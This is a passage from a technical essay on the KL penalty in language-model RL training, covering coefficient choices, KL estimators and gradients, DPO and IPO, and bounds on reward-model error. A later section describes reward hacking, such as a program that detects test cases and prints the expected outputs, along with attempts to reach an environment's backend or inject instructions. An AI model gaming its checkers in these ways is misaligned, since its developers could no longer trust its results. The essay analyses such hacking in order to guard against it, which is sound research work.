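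Feedback control has become less common. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a return to small fixed coefficients, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training code, or no KL term at all. *Pixelis* (2026) still uses feedback control. Its controller targets 0.15 nats per token and adjusts β between 0.001 and 100 based on the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error.

Developers who use a fixed coefficient usually have to try several values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that human ratings of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

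Recent work with automatic rewards mostly uses smaller values or none. *DeepSeek-R1* kept a small penalty, as did *Euston* (2026), which trained a model not to agree with false mathematical statements. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), on judging the steps of tool-using agents, and *PAIR* (2026), on training agents over several turns, used a somewhat larger penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained without the penalty on mathematics and code, and *GLM-5* (2026) removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus.

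| Work | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Learned, with mean 0 and variance 1 | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0 or 1 for correctness, plus a score from 0 to 1 for keeping to one language | 0.001 |
| *Euston* | 0 or 1 | 0.001 |
| *ToolPRMBench* | 0 or 1 | 0.01 |
| *PAIR* | A score for each step | 0.01 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, mathematics | 0 or 1, with −1 for mixing languages | 0 |
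| *GLM-5*, reasoning | Pass or fail | 0 |
| *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, tool use | Share of criteria met, less penalties | 0 |

*ToolPRMBench* uses ten times the coefficient of *Euston* on the same 0/1 scale. Under the pass-rate formula, this barely changes the optimum, which is very close to the filtered model at both values. In most comparisons within one setup, differences among very small coefficients matter little. *AGPO* (2026) tried 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Zero gave the best single-attempt accuracy on all five benchmarks, but beat the worst setting by at most 1.6 percentage points. However, performance declined noticeably when training without the penalty continued for hundreds of steps.

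Larger changes in β have clearer effects. *PAIR* found that training without a penalty oscillated and produced one brief peak in validation success, while a β of 0.01 gave several good checkpoints. At 0.1 or more, learning slowed visibly. Learning also slows at about that value in the simple model of log-odds, but *PAIR* uses a different kind of reward, so the match may be partly coincidence.

The best coefficient also depends on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), adding a KL term to the loss raised all six reported scores in one set of runs, lowered all six in another and had mixed effects in the third. Lambert reports that in training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered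 reward, so the final recipe left it out.

Developers often replace the penalty with a limit on how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current samples. Lambert argues that this drift is now the more pressing problem for agents that take 20 or more turns. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, with no earlier model to use as a reference, and penalised KL from the sampling policy with a β of 0.04. Without this term, GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end. The paper's own method trains the policy toward an explicit target distribution and needs no such penalty. These results suggest that updates need to be stable, but they provide little evidence about the value of a prior, because neither method preserves an original model.

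The Nemotron 3.5 Super recipe includes the kind of replacement the price reading suggests. It gives a reward of −0.25 to any attempt to reach the environment's backend or inject instructions. This penalises a known harm directly but does not protect against harms the developers did not anticipate.

*DeepSeek-R1* kept the penalty but replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to balance exploration with stability. For a pass/fail reward, resetting the reference hardly changes the ideal target, since filtering an already filtered model has no further effect, but it removes the penalty on all the drift so far. With graded rewards, such as the language score, each round also applies the same reward again. That is reasonable if the penalty is meant to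 keep training stable, but on the Bayesian reading it counts the same evidence repeatedly.

*EXPO* (2026) lowers β when the model gets most of a batch wrong and raises it as accuracy improves, which is the reverse of lowering β to zero late in training. The paper's rationale is that a failing policy needs more freedom to explore away from the reference. The pass-rate formula supports the same pattern for a different reason, because the more often the reference already passes, the larger the β that reaches a given target. With an 8-billion-parameter model, *EXPO* raised the chance of solving a problem in at least one of 32 attempts by an average of 2.66 percentage points over GRPO. It also changed which problems the model practised on, so the gain can't be attributed to the β schedule alone.

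## What training code actually penalises

The tilted distribution is the optimum of an objective that contains the exact KL divergence. Like Z, that divergence is a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. How the code uses the estimate determines what the policy moves toward, and one choice that looks reasonable removes the penalty.

### Three estimators

John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, described the three usual estimators in a blog post. For a response y sampled from the policy, let w = ρ(y)/π(y). Then

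k1 = −log w, k2 = ½(log w)², k3 = w − 1 − log w.

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. Its average is exactly right, but single values can be negative and vary widely. k3 adds w − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples, so its average is also right, and it is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is wrong unless the two policies are close.

The two-response prompt from the first section can serve as a one-token example. The reference gives the responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5.

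| | First token (w = 1.8) | Second token (w = 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true KL, but k3 varies much less between samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the noise in another way, with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average.

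### Why a good estimate can give a bad gradient

Training requires the gradient of the KL, which is how fast the KL changes as the network's weights change. Changing the weights alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it leaves out the change in frequencies.

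Training code can add the KL estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate through it. The gradient then accounts only for how the estimate for each response changes. The code can instead subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a constant. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with high estimates less frequent, but the gradient accounts only for how the frequencies of responses change.

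For k1, the part of the gradient captured by placing the penalty in the loss averages to zero. The reference doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the derivative. This leaves the average gradient of log π over the policy's own samples, which is zero because probabilities must sum to 1. Placing the penalty in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient.

In the example, the true KL rises by 0.549 per unit increase in the log-odds of the second token. The estimators give these average gradients:

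| | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 0.549 | 0.281 |
| k3 | 0.400 | 0.149 |

k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, while k2, whose value is wrong, has exactly the right gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove both results. They also prove that k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's method, follows the gradient of the forward KL (they call this direction the reverse). The two k3 entries add up to 0.549, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that putting an estimator such as k3 in both places restores the correct gradient.

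k3 in the reward can even push the wrong way. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy's probability has fallen to 0.1%. The penalty should push the token back up. k1 does so, because its value there is −4.6, and subtracting a negative number raises the reward. k3 is +94.4, so training penalises the policy for producing a token that it should produce more often.

### The optimum under GRPO's penalty

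With β KL(ρ ‖ π) as the penalty, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as

π(y) = β ρ(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the four-response example at β = 1, λ is about 3.016.

| | Proxy reward | Reference | Tilted distribution | Forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.199 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.438 | 0.149 |
| C | 1 | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.045 |
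| D | 3 | 0.010 | 0.108 | 0.608 |

With the same β, the forward-KL optimum produces D 61% of the time, compared with 11% for the tilted distribution. Multiplying both sides of the formula by λ − r(y) and summing over responses shows that λ equals β plus the policy's average reward. Probabilities must be positive, so λ has to exceed every reward. The optimal policy's average reward is therefore within β of the highest reward available, however rare the best response is under the reference policy. If D had a reference probability of one in a million, the forward-KL optimum would still produce it more than half the time, while the tilted distribution would produce it about 0.001% of the time.

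*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a similar bound for GRPO and concludes that GRPO does not combine rewards and the reference policy by logarithmic pooling, the rule that produces the tilted distribution.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the factors by which each penalty scales its push on a sampled response. If the policy has made a response 100 times as likely as it was under the reference, the factor is 4.6 for the correct gradient and 0.99 for k3 in the loss. If the policy has made it 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99. GRPO's penalty therefore only weakly opposes making rare responses common, but strongly opposes making common responses rare. That may help exploration more than the intended penalty would, but it is a poor substitute when the KL term is supposed to discourage responses the reference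 almost never gives, whether as a prior or as a penalty.

### One token at a time

GRPO and many other implementations compute the penalty separately for each token. Tang and Munos show that such losses miss part of the gradient even when each token's estimate is correct, because an early token affects which later tokens the policy chooses, and so the KL at those tokens.

Suppose the reference starts half its answers with token a and half with token b. Answers that start with a always pass the checker, and those that start with b pass half the time. Passing answers that start with a are then twice as common as passing answers that start with b, and the tilted distribution keeps that ratio at any β. With a token-by-token loss at β = 0.25, the ratio instead settles at about 1.1 to 1 with the correct gradient for each token, and 1.7 to 1 with k3. The ratio changes because the loss for choosing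 b doesn't include the KL the policy will need afterwards to make the answer pass.

Lowering β does not fix this. The ratios approach 1 and 1.6, so the policy does not approach the filtered model. Subtracting k1 from the reward avoids the problem if the update for each token includes the penalties on all later tokens. This also limits Liu and colleagues' proof that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, because the proof treats the whole response as one action.

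### Tests of the estimators

Three sets of experiments confirm that k1 in the loss does not work as a penalty. Tang and Munos used it to pull simple policies over 100 options toward a target, but the KL rose. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems with a β of 0.5, and the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Several runs became unstable, including the Llama runs at three of the four β values. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise is responsible.

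Putting k3 in the reward was worse. In Shah and colleagues' runs, it led to partial or complete collapse at every β.

The evidence on k3 in the loss is more mixed. In Tang and Munos's runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, at a β of 0.001, k3 gave about the same reward at a given KL as the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models started much further apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL while k3 made little progress.

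Liu and colleagues found that using k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and gave steadier rewards. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trains models that do not write strictly from left to right. In its experiments, k3 produced rare, extreme spikes that derailed training, and only k2 allowed stable learning.

Shah and colleagues found that training was stable with k3 in the loss, but that k1 in the reward produced better final models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside its training. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). Shah and colleagues measured the policies' entropy and forward KL, but neither explained the difference,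 so the cause is unclear. The two methods also penalise different quantities, so the same β does not give penalties of equal strength.

A correct gradient seems to have made the penalty less harmful to performance, but these gains are not evidence that the penalty itself improves performance. Raising β lowered scores under both methods, and when Shah and colleagues trained a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without any penalty did best.

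### Samples from an older policy

So far the samples have come from the current policy. But large runs usually make several updates with each large batch they generate, so most updates use samples from an older policy, π_old. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 no longer estimates either KL when the tokens come from any source other than the current policy.

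*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by the ratio u = π/π_old and differentiates through the product. The gradient of u is u∇log π, and the gradient of k3 is (1 − w)∇log π, so

∇(u k3) = u (k3 + 1 − w) ∇log π = u k1 ∇log π.

With this correction, the gradient averaged over samples from π_old is correct for that token. Fresh samples also need the correction, because u equals 1 but its derivative is not zero. DeepSeek reports that the uncorrected version puts unbounded weight on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noise degrades samples over time. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes a different fix for fresh samples, an estimator with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

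An exact gradient may not be necessary for stability. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, deliberately using out-of-date samples. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised it with a β of only 0.005, although neither gives the exact gradient in that setting.

Some code subtracts the group's average log-ratio from each response's own, as it does with rewards. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that with N responses per group, this multiplies the expected KL gradient by (N − 1)/N. With eight responses, the effective penalty coefficient is an eighth smaller than β, unless the reward term shrinks in the same way.

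### The trust region and the fixed reference

The clip in PPO and GRPO is separate from the KL penalty. It removes the incentive to push a token's probability outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 times its value under π_old, which creates a trust region around the policy's previous version.

A trust region limits how far the policy moves with each batch, but not how far it moves in total. A token whose probability rises by 20% with each new batch goes from 1% to 38% in 20 batches without any step violating the limit. Training with clipping alone therefore doesn't target a tilted distribution. If the updates keep working, the policy moves toward the highest reward, however far that is from the original model.

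He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the usual combination is too restrictive, because the policy has to stay near both its previous version and the initial model. They replace the two separate restraints with a weighted pair of KL penalties,

β [ α KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t) ],

where π₀ is the initial model and π_t the current policy. This equals a single penalty toward a reference proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α), which moves as the policy moves. The exact optimum of each update is that reference multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

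Repeating the update shows where it leads. Write L_t(y) for log(π_t(y)/π₀(y)). Leaving out constants that only rescale the probabilities,

L_{t+1} = (1 − α) L_t + r/β,

which comes to rest at L = r/(αβ). That is the ordinary tilted distribution with coefficient αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the final target is the same as under a fixed-reference penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, and exact updates would cover 90% of the distance in 22 rounds. The moving part of the reference affects the route and the speed, while the fixed part determines the destination. (He and colleagues rescale rewards within each batch, so in their runs the effective coefficient also varies.)

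On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, PPO with the double penalty beat the initial model in 88% of comparisons judged by a language model, against 81% for standard PPO. Adding clipping to the double-penalty version raised its win rate to 90%. The full method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), trains the policy to imitate its own samples, weighted by reward and closeness to π₀. With Qwen2-7B, DAR averaged 92% over three tasks, against 85% for GRPO.

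DAR also earned more reward at a given KL, but in that comparison He and colleagues measured DAR's KL from the moving reference, so DAR could be further from the initial model at the same reported KL. The gains may come partly from a weaker effective penalty and partly from smoother optimisation. When they set α to 0, leaving only the trust region, DAR wrote needlessly long responses and failed to end 8% of them, so the trust region did not replace the fixed reference in this case.

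### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from recorded comparisons without sampling from the policy. It starts from the tilted distribution and solves for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + β log Z.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, β log Z cancels. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y₁)/ρ(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/ρ(y₂) ) ] ).

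The difference in square brackets, called the gap here, measures how far the policy has shifted the log-odds between the two answers from their value under the reference. If a fraction p of people prefer y₁, the loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p/(1 − p))/β. For D against A in the four-response example, with p = 0.95 and β = 1, this gap is 2.94, which matches the shift in the tilted distribution up to rounding.

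β therefore works only through the data, by converting a preference rate into a shift in log-odds. Nothing in the loss measures KL on the policy's own samples. As Raheja and Pochhi put it in their survey, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, "not during optimization."

This fails when preferences are deterministic. If everyone prefers D, then p = 1 and log(p/(1 − p)) is infinite. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever β is, and the fitted policy eventually stops giving A, even though the reference gives it 60% of the time. This can happen even when real preferences aren't unanimous, because a dataset with one label per pair looks unanimous on every pair. In RLHF, a reward model can also overfit such labels, but its rewards are finite once its training stops, so β still restrains the policy.

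Azar and colleagues designed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to address this. Raheja and Pochhi write the loss as (β × gap − 1)². Its average over mixed labels is lowest when the gap is (2p − 1)/β. The table shows each method's target gap at β = 1.

| Share preferring y₁ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.90 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 |

Under IPO the gap never needs to exceed 1/β, so β still controls the strength of the penalty when labels are unanimous. But IPO also constrains only the pairs in the data.

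A policy can satisfy either loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose people compared only D and A and preferred D, and training lowers D from 0.01 to 0.001 and A from 0.60 to 0.003. The log-ratios are −2.30 and −5.30, so the gap is 3.0, close to the ideal for DPO. But D is now a tenth as likely, and 99.6% of the probability is on responses that nobody compared. The KL penalty in RLHF would reflect that shift as soon as the policy sampled those responses. Raheja and Pochhi call the problem likelihood displacement and attribute it to the limits of offline data, meaning data collected before training.

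The same gap in the loss explains why coverage matters more for DPO. Raheja and Pochhi describe Song and colleagues' result that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data covering the responses of every policy training might reach, while online methods such as PPO need coverage of only the optimal policy's responses. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on recorded comparisons but adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the model. Other researchers use a different divergence, such as chi-squared.

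He et al. compared offline and online DPO with Qwen2-7B. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own answers raised the average win rate over the initial model from 75% to 84%, with gains on all three tasks. This fits the coverage argument. However, the online version also learned from more relevant labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of controlling KL.

### Which results about the optimum still hold

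If the code puts k1 in the reward, uses fresh samples and sums the penalties over later tokens, the tilted distribution is still the exact target. Everything derived from that distribution then applies, except that training usually stops before the policy reaches it.

Under GRPO's penalty, a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference, and options with equal rewards keep their reference proportions within a single choice of token. The log-odds identity and the pass-rate formula no longer hold. For a single choice with a reference pass rate of 10%, a β of 0.23 gives an optimal pass rate of 80% under the forward KL, compared with 90% under the reverse KL. At the small coefficients common in RLVR, the difference in pass rate is negligible, since the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.001 fails only 0.09% of the time. The two penalties differ more in which passing answers the policy gives,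 because the token-by-token loss does not preserve their proportions.

For DPO, the log-odds identity holds on pairs that people compared often enough to reveal a mixed preference. It does not constrain the total probability of the answers in those pairs, so the KL can still be large when the gap between preferred and rejected answers is small.

The Bayesian reading depends most on these details, because a policy trained toward a different optimum is not the posterior. Under the price reading, the penalty per nat is no longer constant. The exploration reading only requires something that pulls the policy back toward options it is abandoning, and k3 in the loss does this. A β that works well in a GRPO run is therefore weak evidence about how strong a prior should be or how large a penalty per nat should be.

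## Which reward errors the penalty can and cannot guard against

A reward model's errors do harm only when the policy produces responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. Let v(y) be the true reward of a response y, r(y) the reward model's score, and e(y) = r(y) − v(y) the error, which is positive when the reward model overrates the response. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift toward overrated responses, but how much this protects depends on how the errors are distributed under the reference policy.

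### A bound on the average error

Tilt the reference by the error instead of the reward:

q(y) = ρ(y) exp(e(y)/β) / E_ref[exp(e/β)],

where E_ref averages over the reference's samples. The KL divergence of any policy π from q cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ ρ) − E[e]/β + log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

Rearranging gives the bound:

E[e] ≤ β KL(π ‖ ρ) + β log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

The first term on the right is the penalty. The second is at least the reference policy's average error and approaches it as β grows. At small β, the largest overratings dominate the second term, even if they are rare. Subtracting the bound from the average proxy reward gives a guaranteed minimum for the average true reward. For the optimal policy, this minimum is β log Z − β log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

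In the four-response example, suppose the true rewards for A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 1 and −1. The proxy reward is then correct for A, B and C but 4 too high for D.

| | Reference | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 2.97 |
| Average true reward | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.97 |
| Average error | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 3.95 |
| Bound on the error | | 0.11 | 0.70 | 3.97 |
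| Guaranteed true reward | | 0.39 | 0.19 | −1.00 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.48 when β is near 1.3 and drops below the reference's 0.38 once β is under about 0.78. The bound guarantees an improvement over the reference at β = 4 but not at β = 1, although the policy improves there too. At β = 0.25 the bound is almost exact, because tilting by the reward and tilting by the error both produce a policy that nearly always gives D.

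As 1/β increases, the optimal policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and true reward under that policy. This covariance is 0.20 under the reference, so a little optimization raises the average true reward. Once the policy gives D often enough, the covariance turns negative and further optimization lowers the average true reward.

The bound also holds with any other positive number in place of β, so we can choose the number that gives the tightest limit. If errors under the reference are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, that limit is s√(2 KL), which rises fastest over the first few nats. A developer cannot compute these limits without knowing the errors, but the limits do show that the average of exp(e/β) under the reference is the feature of the errors that matters.

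### The penalty as a game against an adversary

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) shows that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then subtracts from the reward of each response. Each subtraction also counts against the adversary, by an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the subtraction and is weighted by the response's reference probability.

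Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the charge into a fixed limit. If Δ(y) is the amount subtracted, the adversary may choose any Δ for which

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

The worst permitted change is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)), and its average over the policy's samples equals the penalty. J(π) is therefore the policy's average reward under the worst reward function in the set, and the tilted distribution is the policy that maximizes this worst-case average.

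The adversary's best move against the optimal policy leaves every response with the same reward, β log Z. In the example at β = 1, it lowers the reward of D by 2.38 and those of B and C by 0.38 each, and raises that of A by 0.62, so all four end at 0.62. The agent then gains nothing by changing its policy. Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is characteristic of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

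Under the limit, the adversary can lower some rewards only if it raises others. The limit also keeps the reduction for any one response y below β log(1/ρ(y)), which for D is 4.61 at β = 1 and 1.15 at β = 0.25. The real error of 4 on D is therefore far outside the set at β = 0.25. It is also outside at β = 1, because no errors in the opposite direction on the other responses offset it. At β = 1, subtracting 0.43 from all four errors brings them inside the set, and the guarantee becomes 0.62 − 0.43 = 0.19, as in the table.

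The set of reward errors that the penalty guards against allows larger errors on responses that are rarer under the reference policy, which is reasonable if the reward model was trained on the reference's samples. But β and the reference determine the whole set, and neither contains information about where a particular reward model is wrong. Ortega and Lee's method also produces an adversary for other penalties, including quadratic ones, so the fact that the KL penalty can be written as a game against an adversary does not show that KL is the right penalty.

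*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses one coefficient, b, to control caution about the reward and another, β, to control distance from the reference, and allows them to differ. It replaces each reward with a cautious estimate, −b log E[exp(−r/b)], where the average is over the rewards r that a response might plausibly deserve. If D is equally likely to deserve 3 or −1, its average reward is 1, but its cautious estimate at b = 1 is −0.33. This correction lowers the reward only where it is uncertain, whereas the KL penalty treats a rare response the same way whether or not the reward model is sure about it.

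The adversarial result mostly supports the reading in which KL stands for harm outside the network. It makes that reading somewhat more concrete, because a policy can pick up more reward error as it moves away from the reference. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) also lists uncertainty about the model among the things its objective captures. On this reading, β should depend on the size of the reward model's errors and not on the amount of computation required.

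### Rare errors of enormous size

The bound gives no protection if E_ref[exp(e/β)] is infinite. This happens at every β when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely with such errors.

Their theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Leave the proportions within each side of the threshold alone. The average reward rises by about c or more, because the extra probability of roughly c/t falls on rewards larger than t. The KL is at most about

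(c/t) × log(1 / P(r > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this quantity goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the reference's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. With c = 1 and t = 100, the policy gets a reward above 100 once in a hundred responses, compared with once in a million for the reference. This adds about 1.5 to the average reward at a KL of 0.08 nats. With t = 10,000, the gain is the same but the KL is only 0.002 nats. If the chance is instead e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same construction adds about 1 to the average reward. The KL is then 0.94 nats for t = 100 and almost exactly 1 nat for t = 10,000, so going further into the tail no longer reduces the KL.

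Kwa and colleagues also prove that a small KL can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while its true reward stays close to the reference's.

The outlook is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In that case the true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls, provided that it has no upper limit under the reference. The reason is that exp(r/β) splits into exp(v/β) × exp(e/β). With independence, the factor for the error cancels when we look at the distribution of true reward alone, and the policy selects for true reward as if the proxy had no errors. If both parts are normally distributed with standard deviations s_v and s_e, the true reward rises by s_v²/β and the error by s_e²/β. Half of the gain in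 proxy reward is then real if the two standard deviations are equal. (The argument needs E_ref[exp(e/β)] to stay finite at small β, which is true of normal errors but not of errors with exponential tails.)

The problem also arises with a different method of selection. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only the reference's responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, with no KL term. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the kept responses approaches the reference's average as the threshold rises. This matters for the Bayesian reading because the resulting policy is an exact conditional distribution, yet in the limit its average true reward is no better than the prior's.

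Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in real reward models. The errors cannot be observed directly, so they examined the rewards of two open models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's rewards on random tokens and Starling's on Llama's text were approximately normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

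Sampling gives little information about extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored very highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem requires the opposite, a large increase in average reward for a small KL divergence.

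These tests suggest that the worst case is unlikely for those two models, but they don't rule it out. Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors, not proof, and a stronger search might find worse sequences. A network with a limited input length has a highest possible reward, so its rewards can only be approximately heavy-tailed. Even if the reward were truly heavy-tailed, training might not find the policies in the theorem.

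Kwa and colleagues consider independence the less plausible assumption. They describe a case where the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy is accurate except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, to which it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but the highest proxy scores mostly go to overrated responses from that middle range. Selecting for high proxy scores therefore cannot raise the average true reward much above 1. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experiments have found overoptimization with reward models whose tails look light.

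The simplest defence against heavy tails is to bound the reward, although clipping can introduce a new error if true rewards can be very large, as with profits in stock trading. A different penalty can also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence of order above 1, which gives more weight to large probability ratios than KL does, prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails.

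### Exploits that score the same as honest answers

In RLVR the reward is usually 0 or 1, so no single error can be very large. The typical error is rewarding an output that passes the checker without solving the problem, such as a program that detects the test cases and prints the expected outputs.

Responses with equal rewards keep their reference proportions at the optimum. So if exploits and honest answers both get a reward of 1, exploits make up the same share of passing answers at every β as they do under the reference. Korbak and colleagues describe the optimum as a Bayesian posterior. On that reading, passing is no evidence of honesty, because an observation that fits two explanations equally well leaves their odds unchanged.

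Suppose the reference gives an honest passing answer 9.5% of the time and an exploit 0.5% of the time. As β approaches zero, these rates rise to 95% and 5%. Both kinds of answer become ten times as common, and the true reward never falls. On a harder problem, the reference might give an honest passing answer once in 10,000 attempts and exploit the checker once in 100. About 99% of the optimal policy's passing answers are then exploits, whatever the value of β. A large β reduces exploits only by reducing passing answers of both kinds.

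A small difference in reward can also remove this protection. If the exploit receives 0.1 more reward than the honest answer, perhaps through a bonus for short programs, its odds grow by a factor of exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.01 that factor is about 22,000, which raises a 5% share to 99.9%. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained policies keep the reference's proportions.

A KL penalty therefore cannot fix a faulty checker or reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a wrong proxy without fixing the proxy. The paper recommends correcting the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this by fine-tuning a reward model to give low estimates where it is likely to overrate responses. It reports that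 policies trained with this reward model resisted reward hacking without any KL term.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty when the reward model was trained only on the reference policy's responses. If m(y) = π(y)/ρ(y) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response y, then KL is the average of log m over the policy's samples, while the chi-squared divergence is the average of m minus 1. The chi-squared divergence therefore penalises a hundredfold increase in a response's probability far more than KL does.

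Chi-squared divergence has a direct connection to reward error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E[|e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(E_ref[e²]).

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's samples, and fitting a reward model minimises something close to this. The KL bound instead depends on the average of exp(e/β), which can be very large even when the reward model's squared error is small.

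Huang and colleagues combine half the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence. Where the KL optimum satisfies log m = (r − c)/β, with c a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the optimum under their penalty satisfies

m + log m = (r − c)/β.

For rewards between 0 and R, the largest possible m is now around 1 + R/β instead of exp(R/β). In the four-response example, this changes the true reward considerably:

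| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, KL penalty | 0.46 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| True reward, mixed penalty | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

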